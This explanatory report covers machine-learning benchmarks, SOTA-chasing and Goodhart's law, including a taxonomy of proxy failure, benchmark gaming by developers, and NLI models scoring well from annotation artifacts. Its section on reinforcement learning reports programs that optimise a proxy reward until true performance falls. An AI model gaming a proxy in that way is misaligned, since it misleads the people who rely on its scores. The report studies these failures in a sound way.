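# SOTA-chasing and Goodhart's law in machine learning research

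## What is a leaderboard, and what is SOTA-chasing?

In machine learning, people build programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Researchers compare these programs mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with data and a scoring rule. A leaderboard publicly ranks programs by their benchmark scores. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is the state of the art, or SOTA. SOTA-chasing, in the broad sense, means organising research around beating that score.

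### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a company receives thousands of letters a year and wants a program that picks out the complaints. Staff read 1,000 old letters and mark each one "complaint" or "other". The company gives 900 of the marked letters to anyone who wants to build a program. These letters are the training data, and builders may use them however they like. The company uses the other 100 letters, called the test set, to score each program. No program is supposed to have learned from the test set. A program's accuracy is the share of the 100 test letters that it labels correctly.

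Three teams send in a program, and the company publishes the results.

| Rank | System | Correct answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| 2 | B | 84 of 100 | 84% |
| 3 | A | 78 of 100 | 78% |

The table is a leaderboard, and the state of the art on this benchmark is 86%. A fourth team that wants the record has to get at least 87 letters right.

The reason for holding back 100 letters is that a program could store all 900 training letters with their labels, score 100% on them, and be useless on any new letter. What the company cares about is how system C will do on letters that neither C nor its builders have seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe this in statistical terms. The empirical error is the average error on the test examples, which for C is 14 wrong answers out of 100, or 0.14. The expected error is the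 average error that C would make over the whole population from which the test letters came, and nobody can observe that directly. In symbols:

empirical error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the program, xᵢ is a test letter, yᵢ is its true label, n is the number of test letters, and ℓ is the scoring rule, which in this example gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. X and Y are a letter and its label drawn at random from the population, and E is the average over all such draws. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the leaderboard number is a sound estimate of the number the company wants when the test data are independent of the program, the test examples are independent draws from one unchanging population, and there are enough of them.

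### How the shared test became the main method

Researchers in computer handwriting recognition had most of these elements by the early 1960s. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how two engineers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its method on its own material. One published method was 78.4% accurate in its inventors' tests but only 19.6% accurate on the Bell Labs characters. Highleyman then mailed copies of the data to anyone who paid for the cards and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, later trained it on the characters of 40 of the writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which Orr and Kang think is probably the first documented split into training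 and test data.

A funding crisis turned this habit into a rule. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had paid for artificial intelligence research since the early 1960s with few conditions and little measurement. It cut the funding when the results fell short of the promises. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and archives to trace what happened next. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had a small budget for speech recognition, and his agency was sceptical. He proposed a contest in which the grant would go to the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from unseen recordings. Every team would have to share its methods.

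Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University sent a system built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies sent a statistical model of a kind that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. The next year five more teams entered, and it won clearly. Everyone involved knew that counting correct words was crude, since a wrong "the" counts as much as a wrong verb. Even so, the count settled a dispute between two schools that years of argument had not, and this early success largely explains why the method spread.

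The linguist Mark Liberman sets out the rules of these "common tasks" in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). The organisers published a detailed definition of the task beforehand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body with no competing system, wrote the scoring software and gave it away. Participants received training data and practice test data, while the organisers kept the real test data back for periodic public evaluations. Some researchers complained that the evaluations were like being in first grade again. But the free software let laboratories score themselves whenever they wanted, and Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Progress came mostly in small steps, and an improvement of 1% was reason to celebrate.

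Public rankings followed, and one of the best known was a page on the computer scientist Yann LeCun's personal website. It listed the error rates of different methods on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces the page as it stood in February 1999, when the simplest method misread 12% of the test digits and the best misread 0.7%. Accuracy has since reached about 99.87%, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. Koch and Peterson find that a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for getting a paper into a leading machine learning conference, although such a result was not enough by itself.

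The Netflix Prize brought the format to a much wider public. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings for training and kept about three million secret. Teams could upload predictions once a day, as a contestant explains in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Netflix used half of the secret ratings for the public leaderboard and the other half to decide the prize. Only Netflix could see the scores on the second half, so that nobody could win by tailoring a system to the public scores. The leading teams had cut the error by more than 8.5% within 18 months, but reaching 10% took more than another year. By the end, 5,169 teams had made 44,014 submissions.

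For most researchers, though, ImageNet was the benchmark that mattered in those years. Its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 AlexNet beat every other entry by more than ten percentage points. It was a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple adjustable units. Its design was close to one that LeCun had published in 1989, but its builders trained it on graphics cards, which let them make it far larger. Koch and Peterson show that publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat.

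The practice carried over to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. A single model can attempt almost any task that can be put into words, so developers report scores on dozens of benchmarks. Orr and Kang note that when Google introduced its Gemini models, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30. One of these was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that chief executives now recite their MMLU scores to shareholders. Benchmarks also stop being useful sooner than they used to. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the leading benchmarks as largely saturated by mid-2026, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum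 for the test to separate them. Researchers respond by making new ones, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that new benchmarks now appear and are beaten on a regular schedule.

### Two meanings of SOTA-chasing

People mostly use "SOTA-chasing" as a complaint. Some critics define it narrowly as writing papers that report record numbers but add little of lasting value to the literature. Under that definition, SOTA-chasing is bad regardless of the evidence. AlexNet's builders entered a contest and won by making an old design bigger, and the result redirected the field. Under the narrow definition, their work avoids the label only because it turned out to matter, which nobody could have known from their approach.

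In its broader, neutral sense, SOTA-chasing is research organised around getting the top score, whether or not anyone learns something from it. This includes both a student adjusting an existing system to gain a tenth of a point and a company building a new one from scratch. From here on, this report uses the broader sense because the narrow one already includes a judgment of the research.

There is little doubt that much of the field practices SOTA-chasing in the broader sense. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Hardt's term "iron rule" for the norm that a new method is justified largely by outperforming the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Hardt goes further and calls leaderboard climbing the main way machine learning advances. People who want the field to change describe it in much the same way. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be the unit of value in machine learning,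 objects that researchers judge work by benchmark numbers. Lotfi and colleagues also want other ways of judging research, but they call the reliance on benchmarks unusually effective. The disagreement is over whether the practice does more good than harm.

### What a score stands in for

The score on these 100 letters is a convenient substitute for what the company wants, since the letters already have labels and nobody needs a program to classify them. The thing people want to know or improve is the goal, and the number they measure in its place is the proxy. A benchmark score is a proxy for several goals at once, and people often switch between these goals without noticing.

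Sometimes people use a score to judge whether a system has an ability. They then take System C's 86% to mean that C can recognise a complaint, and an ImageNet score to mean that a program can recognise what is in a photograph. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure is called its construct validity, a term from psychological testing. It depends heavily on what is in the test. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog, so a good part of the score reflects skill at telling dogs apart. *Datasets* concludes from this kind of dependence that a sentence such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" has no truth value, because the figure would change with a different collection of images. That seems right for the sentence as it stands. Naming the benchmark would give it a truth value, but it would then claim much less.

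Researchers more often want to know which method is better. In the example, they want to infer that the technique behind C beats the technique behind B and would do so again on somebody else's letters. Engineers rely on this inference when they pick a method from the top of a leaderboard and train it on their own data instead of trying every candidate. A comparison can be right about the systems tested and still mislead about the methods behind them. In the 1990s, a technique called the support vector machine did as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, which was one reason many researchers lost interest in neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues call the shift reasonable at the time but misleading in the long run, because the data and hardware that neural networks needed arrived only later.

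A buyer or a manager has a third goal, a useful product, and the Netflix Prize shows that a winning entry may not provide one. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the 10% mark in June 2009 and won the million dollars with a system that combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never put it into service, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Orr and Kang add that the business had also changed. Netflix had started streaming in 2007 and could now see what customers watched and when they stopped, so predicting their star ratings had become much less useful. The winning score was genuine, but the contest did not account for the work of running the system, and its target stayed fixed while the company's needs changed.

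Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score by itself supports only a claim about one system on one set of data. Broader claims also need assumptions, which differ from claim to claim. For instance, an agency that picks a weather model by its benchmark score has to assume that the scoring rule reflects how much forecasting errors harm the people who act on the forecast. A claim about which method is better doesn't need that assumption, but it does need the ranking to hold on other data.

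All these assumptions can be sound when a benchmark is released. Thousands of people then try to raise the score, with publication, money and reputation depending on it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. Yet people optimised for DARPA's crude count of words from the start, and it was still enough to identify the more effective approach to speech recognition. When does optimising for a score break its link to the ability, method or product it stands for?

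## What does Goodhart's law say, and in what ways can a proxy fail?

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971 and had trouble running it, as the economist Charles Goodhart relates in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Other countries had similar trouble. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them picked a proxy, some measure of the total amount of money in the economy. Each bank chose the measure that had moved most steadily with the nation's income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock explained part of that, but Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had made their targets.

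Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on a few observations and no deeper analysis.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the law with a hypothetical case in which wedding ring sales predict the number of births the following year. A government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, and couples marry without them. The pattern was real, but it depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to change. The economist Robert Lucas made much the same argument in the 1970s. Steele thinks Lucas's version is less pessimistic because it allows forecasters to correct a model by including people's reactions. Goodhart thinks his own version is broader because it also covers officials. Once they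 have announced a target, they want to report success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have stated the idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, which is close to the case of benchmarks, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions.

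The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell them apart. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, and the students may well have learned more than their predecessors.

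These sentences predict different things, though people quote them interchangeably. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of a chatbot ranking called Chatbot Arena, uses Goodhart's sentence as its epigraph and then gives Strathern's as the law. Goodhart warned policymakers that a relationship will tend to change when they rely on it. Campbell wrote about people corrupting a number, and added that the underlying activity suffers. Strathern dropped the word "tend" and extended the claim to any measure, which makes her version easy to remember but probably too strong.

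### A model of choosing by proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, replace the slogan with a small model. A system can be in any of a set S of possible states. Each state s has a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s), both of them numbers. A "regulator", meaning whoever does the choosing, would like a high G(s) but cannot act on it directly. The regulator therefore sets a threshold c and allows only the states whose proxy value reaches it:

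A = {s ∈ S : M(s) ≥ c}

On a leaderboard, each state is a program somebody could submit. M(s) is its benchmark score, and G(s) is how well it would do the job people want done. A buyer who considers only the top few systems is a regulator with a high c.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen, which Garrabrant proposed in an earlier essay, and warn that several often occur together.

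### Regressional: selecting for luck

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

A system can score high because it is good or because noise raised its result, so choosing high scorers selects for quality and luck.

Suppose that across all submitted systems G follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the noise is independent of G and follows the same distribution. The expected goal value of a system with score m is then

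E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = m/2

A system that scores 3 therefore has an expected goal value of 1.5, and luck accounts for the other 1.5. The noise averages zero across all systems but is positive on average among those chosen for high scores. The table shows what happens as the regulator raises the threshold.

| Threshold c | Share of systems kept | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation of goal and proxy among those kept |
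| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 | 0.31 |

Raising the threshold always raises the average goal value here, so a buyer who just wants the best system should still choose the one with the top score. But the score overstates how good the chosen systems are, and by more as the selection gets stricter. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and say it is unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error to select for.

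On the complaints leaderboard, system C beat system B by 86 letters to 84 on a test set of 100. Some of that lead may come from which letters happened to be in the test set, and a record score is especially likely to include such luck (the winner's curse).

### Extremal: leaving familiar territory

People learn how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary cases, but strong selection produces unusual ones, where the relationship may not hold. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps a player, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

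Extremal Goodhart has two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that is nearly right for ordinary cases:

M = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ)

Here G′ is the error from the simplification. In a made-up example, the proxy for a written answer's usefulness is its length x in hundreds of words, and its true usefulness is x − x²/20, so the error G′ is x²/20. Among answers of up to 200 words, the error never exceeds 0.2, and hardly anyone would notice it. Someone who selects for length would soon notice it, because the error grows faster than the length. An answer of 1,000 words has a proxy value of 10 and a usefulness of 5, and one of 2,000 words has a proxy value of 20 and no usefulness. Manheim and Garrabrant point to the same mistake in machine learning, where a builder fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms look negligible in the available data.

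In the other subtype, a change of regime, a different relationship takes over beyond some point a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a

G = M + y where M > a

The constants x and y are different corrections. For example, a wind gauge might be accurate up to the wind speed it was designed for but read too low in a storm. Better analysis of ordinary cases can reveal a missing term in a formula, but more data from calm days won't show how the gauge behaves in a storm.

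*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes such a case. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 US states grades mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. These features plausibly correlate with good writing when students are trying to write well. But nonsense essays that a program generated from sophisticated words also scored well.

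Benchmarks for machine translation and summarisation have a similar weakness. They often use BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with versions written by people. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), models tuned to maximise these scores may write text that scores well but is less useful to readers. Overlap can be a fair guide to quality among texts that were not written to maximise it.

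### Causal: changing the state instead of choosing it

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator changes a state to raise the proxy, rather than only picking among existing states as in the previous cases. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and invalidate the model, even if it was perfectly correct before. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene.

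A regulator can intervene on a shared cause of the goal and the proxy. Suppose two school tests correlate because both depend partly on general test-taking skill, and a teacher drills that skill. Scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because pupils now differ less in that skill. Let the proxy be M = X + e₁ and the goal be G = X + e₂, where the shared cause X and the two error terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between M and G is 0.5. If the regulator fixes X at 3 for everybody, the average goal value rises to 3, but the correlation drops to zero, so further selection on M would not improve G.

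The regulator may also intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. For example, what a program has learned determines its answers, which determine its score. A team that feeds the program the correct answers to the test letters raises the score without improving the program's ability to recognise complaints. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher who wants to know how much a class has learned changes the grades.

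This can happen on a benchmark by accident. Suppose a team honestly wants to know how good its program is, but some of the test letters slip into its training data. The team has unknowingly intervened on the answers, and the score no longer shows how good the program is.

Misunderstanding the causes can also do damage when the regulator only selects. Thomas and Uminsky discuss a study that searched medical records for predictors of stroke and found that accidental injuries and benign breast lumps were among the best. The records did not show who had had a stroke. They showed who had gone to a doctor, received the tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, so the model largely found people who use a lot of health care. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the proxy had an additional cause that the analysis ignored:

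Metric ~ normal(X + Goal, σ²)

They class the result as regressional or extremal, depending on how X behaves. It is not causal Goodhart, since nobody changed anything.

### Adversarial: other people respond

The fourth type involves agents, meaning people or organisations with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the regulator offers an incentive.

Without one, an agent may still know which proxy the regulator is going to use, and act first. They name the main example after Campbell's law. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, the model is

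M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The regulator's proxy, M_R, contains an irrelevant component, X. The agent has seen this proxy and selects states in which the product of X and the agent's own goal, G_A, is high. X and G_A are both strongly positive in some of these states and both strongly negative in others. The regulator then selects for a high M_R, which discards most of the negative states because a low X lowers M_R, and leaves mostly states in which G_A is high.

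Manheim and Garrabrant say that if X follows normal(μ, σ²), the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over the full set of states and becomes positive only in the part that the regulator selects. That needs an extra condition. When X is independent of G_A, the covariance is

Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² · X] − E[G_A] · E[G_A · X] = E[X] · Var(G_A)

This is zero only if X has mean zero (or if G_A never varies). If X has mean 1 and variance 1 and G_A is standard normal, the correlation between G_A and M_A is about 0.71 before the regulator does anything. The mechanism still works after this correction. Let G_R, X and G_A be independent standard normal variables, and let the regulator demand M_R ≥ 3. The average X among the selected states is then about 1.75, as in the table above, and the correlation between G_A and M_A rises from 0 to about 0.92.

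When the regulator does offer an incentive, the agent's goal becomes the old goal plus the regulator's proxy:

G_A(new) = G_A(old) + M_R

Manheim and Garrabrant call the results cobra effects, after a story they treat as possibly untrue. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, people began breeding cobras for the money, and the country ended up with more of them. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the proxy, such as breeding, that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among existing states, but selects hard enough to create an extremal effect or worsen a regressional one.

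A better-documented case comes from English hospitals, where the government set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were.

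On a leaderboard, the agent might be a company that tests many versions of a model privately and publishes only the best result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the term "benchmark gaming" for any strategic action meant to improve one model's position. For leaderboards that combine many tasks, it also calculates the smallest share of tasks a developer would have to target in training to put a given model in first place.

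### Does the taxonomy hold together?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original essay, raises several objections, the most serious being that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. A seven-foot basketball player will on average still be better than one who is six foot three, so height was a decent but imperfect measure of skill and remains one among tall people. The measure hasn't collapsed, and it is unsurprising that an imperfect measure leads to imperfect choices.

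Whether this is right depends on which statistic is supposed to collapse. In the worked example, each additional point of score corresponds to half a point of goal value at every threshold, so the relationship a buyer would use to predict quality is unchanged. But the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.31, because selection narrows the spread of the scores much more than the spread of the luck. At a threshold of 3, selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores by about two-thirds and that of the luck by only about a quarter. This effect is mentioned briefly in the objection but set aside as not what Garrabrant had in mind.

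The central banks of the 1970s had a worse problem because the predictive relationship itself had changed. So the objection seems correct about what Goodhart meant, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match the original discussions. The category is still worth keeping when discussing leaderboards, because readers often take a record score at face value and are misled whether or not a statistician would have expected the error.

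Another complaint is that "adversarial" covers too much. The same response suggests splitting the category by how an incentive goes wrong. Sometimes the best outcome under the incentive is not the one people wanted. In other cases the best outcome is right, but the incentive discourages some of the steps towards it. For example, a tax that takes 10% of a person's income below some limit and 15% above it gives people just under the limit a reason not to earn more. Executives who inflate their reported earnings to get a bonus may belong in another group, since they corrupt the information itself.

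The response also questions whether it makes sense to define three categories statistically and the fourth by who is involved, though its author has since accepted that this may be unavoidable. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper already admitted the adversarial category was less clear than the others. In later work, Manheim concluded that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

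That reply helps, but it means "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, while the other labels describe what happened to the numbers. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changing grades is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial Goodhart if the teacher works for someone else who relies on the grades. In machine learning, the same researchers often build the systems, review the papers and use the scores, so one act can easily fit both labels.

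The model also assumes a single goal. Manheim (2020) treats the failure of this assumption as a separate problem. If the members of a committee want incompatible things, there may be no number that tracks what all of them want. Benchmarks raise a similar problem because people use the same score to judge an ability, a research method and a product. The score can keep tracking one of these after it has stopped tracking another.

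Even so, the distinctions are useful because critics tend to treat different failures as one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the decline of benchmarks to training on data that includes the test questions, selective reporting and tuning for the tastes of raters, and treats all three as instances of one law. Training on the questions intervenes on the answers, while selective reporting picks out lucky results. Tuning for raters can push a model towards kinds of answers on which nobody had checked the ratings. A fresh set of questions would expose the first two problems, but might not expose the third if the same raters judged the new answers.

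### Overstating, stalling and doing harm

Someone who invokes Goodhart's law against a leaderboard may mean that the top score overstates how good the winner is, that raising the score further no longer improves anything, or that chasing it makes systems worse. These claims need different evidence. If a system scores lower on a fresh test than on the old one, that shows only that the old score was too high, and systems could still be improving steadily.

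*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) refines this into four outcomes, each described by what happens as the regulator keeps raising a threshold m and accepts only cases where the proxy M exceeds m.

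| Outcome | Average goal value, E[G given M > m] | Correlation of goal and proxy among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Approaches zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The worked example of regressional Goodhart is benign. With the variances from that example, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for normal distributions gives a correlation of about √2/m for large m. As m grows, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but the average goal value, about m/2, keeps growing. The upper second-class degree may also be benign, if students really are learning more.

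For the weak outcome, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a goal that cannot exceed a maximum. Let G be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let the error follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, independent of G. Without selection, the average goal value is 0.5. Selection raises it to 0.90 by the time the threshold reaches 1. Higher thresholds only find systems with larger errors, so further increases in the score no longer indicate a higher goal value, but the average stays at 0.90.

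Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case of Goodhart's law by making the error depend on the goal. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. For one choice of constants, a regulator who demands a proxy value above 100 gets an average goal value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 from choosing at random.

The outcome depends largely on how common huge errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more frequent than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error is independent of the goal and has a heavier tail than the goal does, the correlation between goal and proxy can turn negative among the top scorers. Their rough limit for heavy-tailed errors is that a regulator should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between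 goal and proxy. With a correlation of 0.99 that is at least the top 14%, and with 0.9 about the top half. Their limit for normally distributed errors is so loose that with a correlation of 0.99 a regulator could safely pick one candidate in about 50 billion.

A leaderboard picks the top scorer from hundreds or thousands of candidates, so the kind of error in the scores matters a great deal. Error from the chance selection of letters for the test set has a thin tail, meaning that large deviations are very unlikely, because accuracy is an average over many separate answers. But a program that has memorised the test set can score 100% with no ability at all, and even one such program among thousands of candidates will rank first.

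*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often pursuing a proxy does harm in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program learns to cross for a reward. The researchers mixed a true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions to get a series of proxies, then trained programs on each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the true reward first rose and later fell. In the other 80.7%, it never dropped below its earlier peak. These percentages depend on how many poor proxies the researchers included, so they can't be used to estimate how often benchmarks do harm. But the result does count against reading Strathern's sentence as a law without exceptions.

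## How did models pass a language test without reading half of each question?

The best-known case of a benchmark score that overstated an ability comes from natural language inference, or NLI. A program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides what the premise implies about the hypothesis. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" means that it could be either. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", each of these hypotheses gets a different label:

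| Label | Hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Researchers used accuracy on labelled pairs as a proxy for language understanding. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) explains why. To do well on this task, a program has to handle tense, belief, quantities and ambiguous words, and it needs little besides a good representation of what sentences mean.

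The main hand-labelled sets had fewer than a thousand pairs each. To build a larger set, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, paid about 2,500 online crowd workers to write sentences for new pairs. The workers saw captions of photographs but not the photographs themselves. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became three hypotheses, so every pair came with a label and each label covered a third of the data.

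This produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. It was a careful dataset by the field's usual standards. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each pair in about a tenth of the corpus, including the whole test set, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs.

Williams and colleagues used the same procedure to build MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, travel guides, government reports and fiction. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

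### A classifier that never received the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues removed every premise and trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. FastText considers only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a text contains. Without a premise the question has no proper answer, since "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true of some photographs and false of others. A program that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

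| Test set | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The hypotheses therefore contained clues to their own labels. Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artifacts, which are patterns created by how people wrote or labelled the data.

Several groups found this at about the same time. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, credit a student with discovering it independently in a course project. They also describe a similar case from 2017, on a benchmark where a program had to choose which of two endings was right for a four-sentence story. Another team reached the state of the art by ignoring the story and looking at the writing style of the endings.

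Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets, and on six of them it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, beating the best published result from a program that also had the premises, which was 80.6%.

The clues differed from one dataset to another. The record-beating result came from hypotheses stating that a person or thing was sentient or aware of an event. Anyone can guess that this is true of experts and false of a campaign. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias because it reflects real knowledge of the world. In another dataset, software had swapped words in existing sentences, which often made the false hypotheses ungrammatical. In a sample of hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly, 20% of those not entailed were grammatical,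 compared with 88% of those entailed.

### Where the clues came from

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. For example, a dataset might have 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and a word that occurs in ten of them, nine of which are contradictions. The top is then 9/300, or 0.03, and the bottom is 10/300 × 1/3, or about 0.011. The word and the label occur together 2.7 times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is the logarithm of 2.7, about 1. An unrelated word would have a PMI of zero.

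Rare words can get a high PMI by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each raw count. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, then has a count of 103 for contradiction and 100 each for entailment and neutral, so its PMI with contradiction is close to zero.

The words that stood out suggest how workers wrote the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses often contained general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which a worker can get by making "dog", "guitar" or "beach" less specific. Neutral ones added details that could be true or false, with words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", or gave a reason or purpose. Contradictions used "nobody", "no" and "never". They also used "sleeping", because a sleeping person isn't doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Poliak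 and colleagues found "Nobody" 52 times in the SNLI sentences they counted, always in a contradiction.

Length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, counting punctuation marks as words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

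The classifier did well by combining many weak clues that someone reading the pairs one at a time would probably not notice. Even the most informative words each appeared in at most about 8% of the hypotheses with their label.

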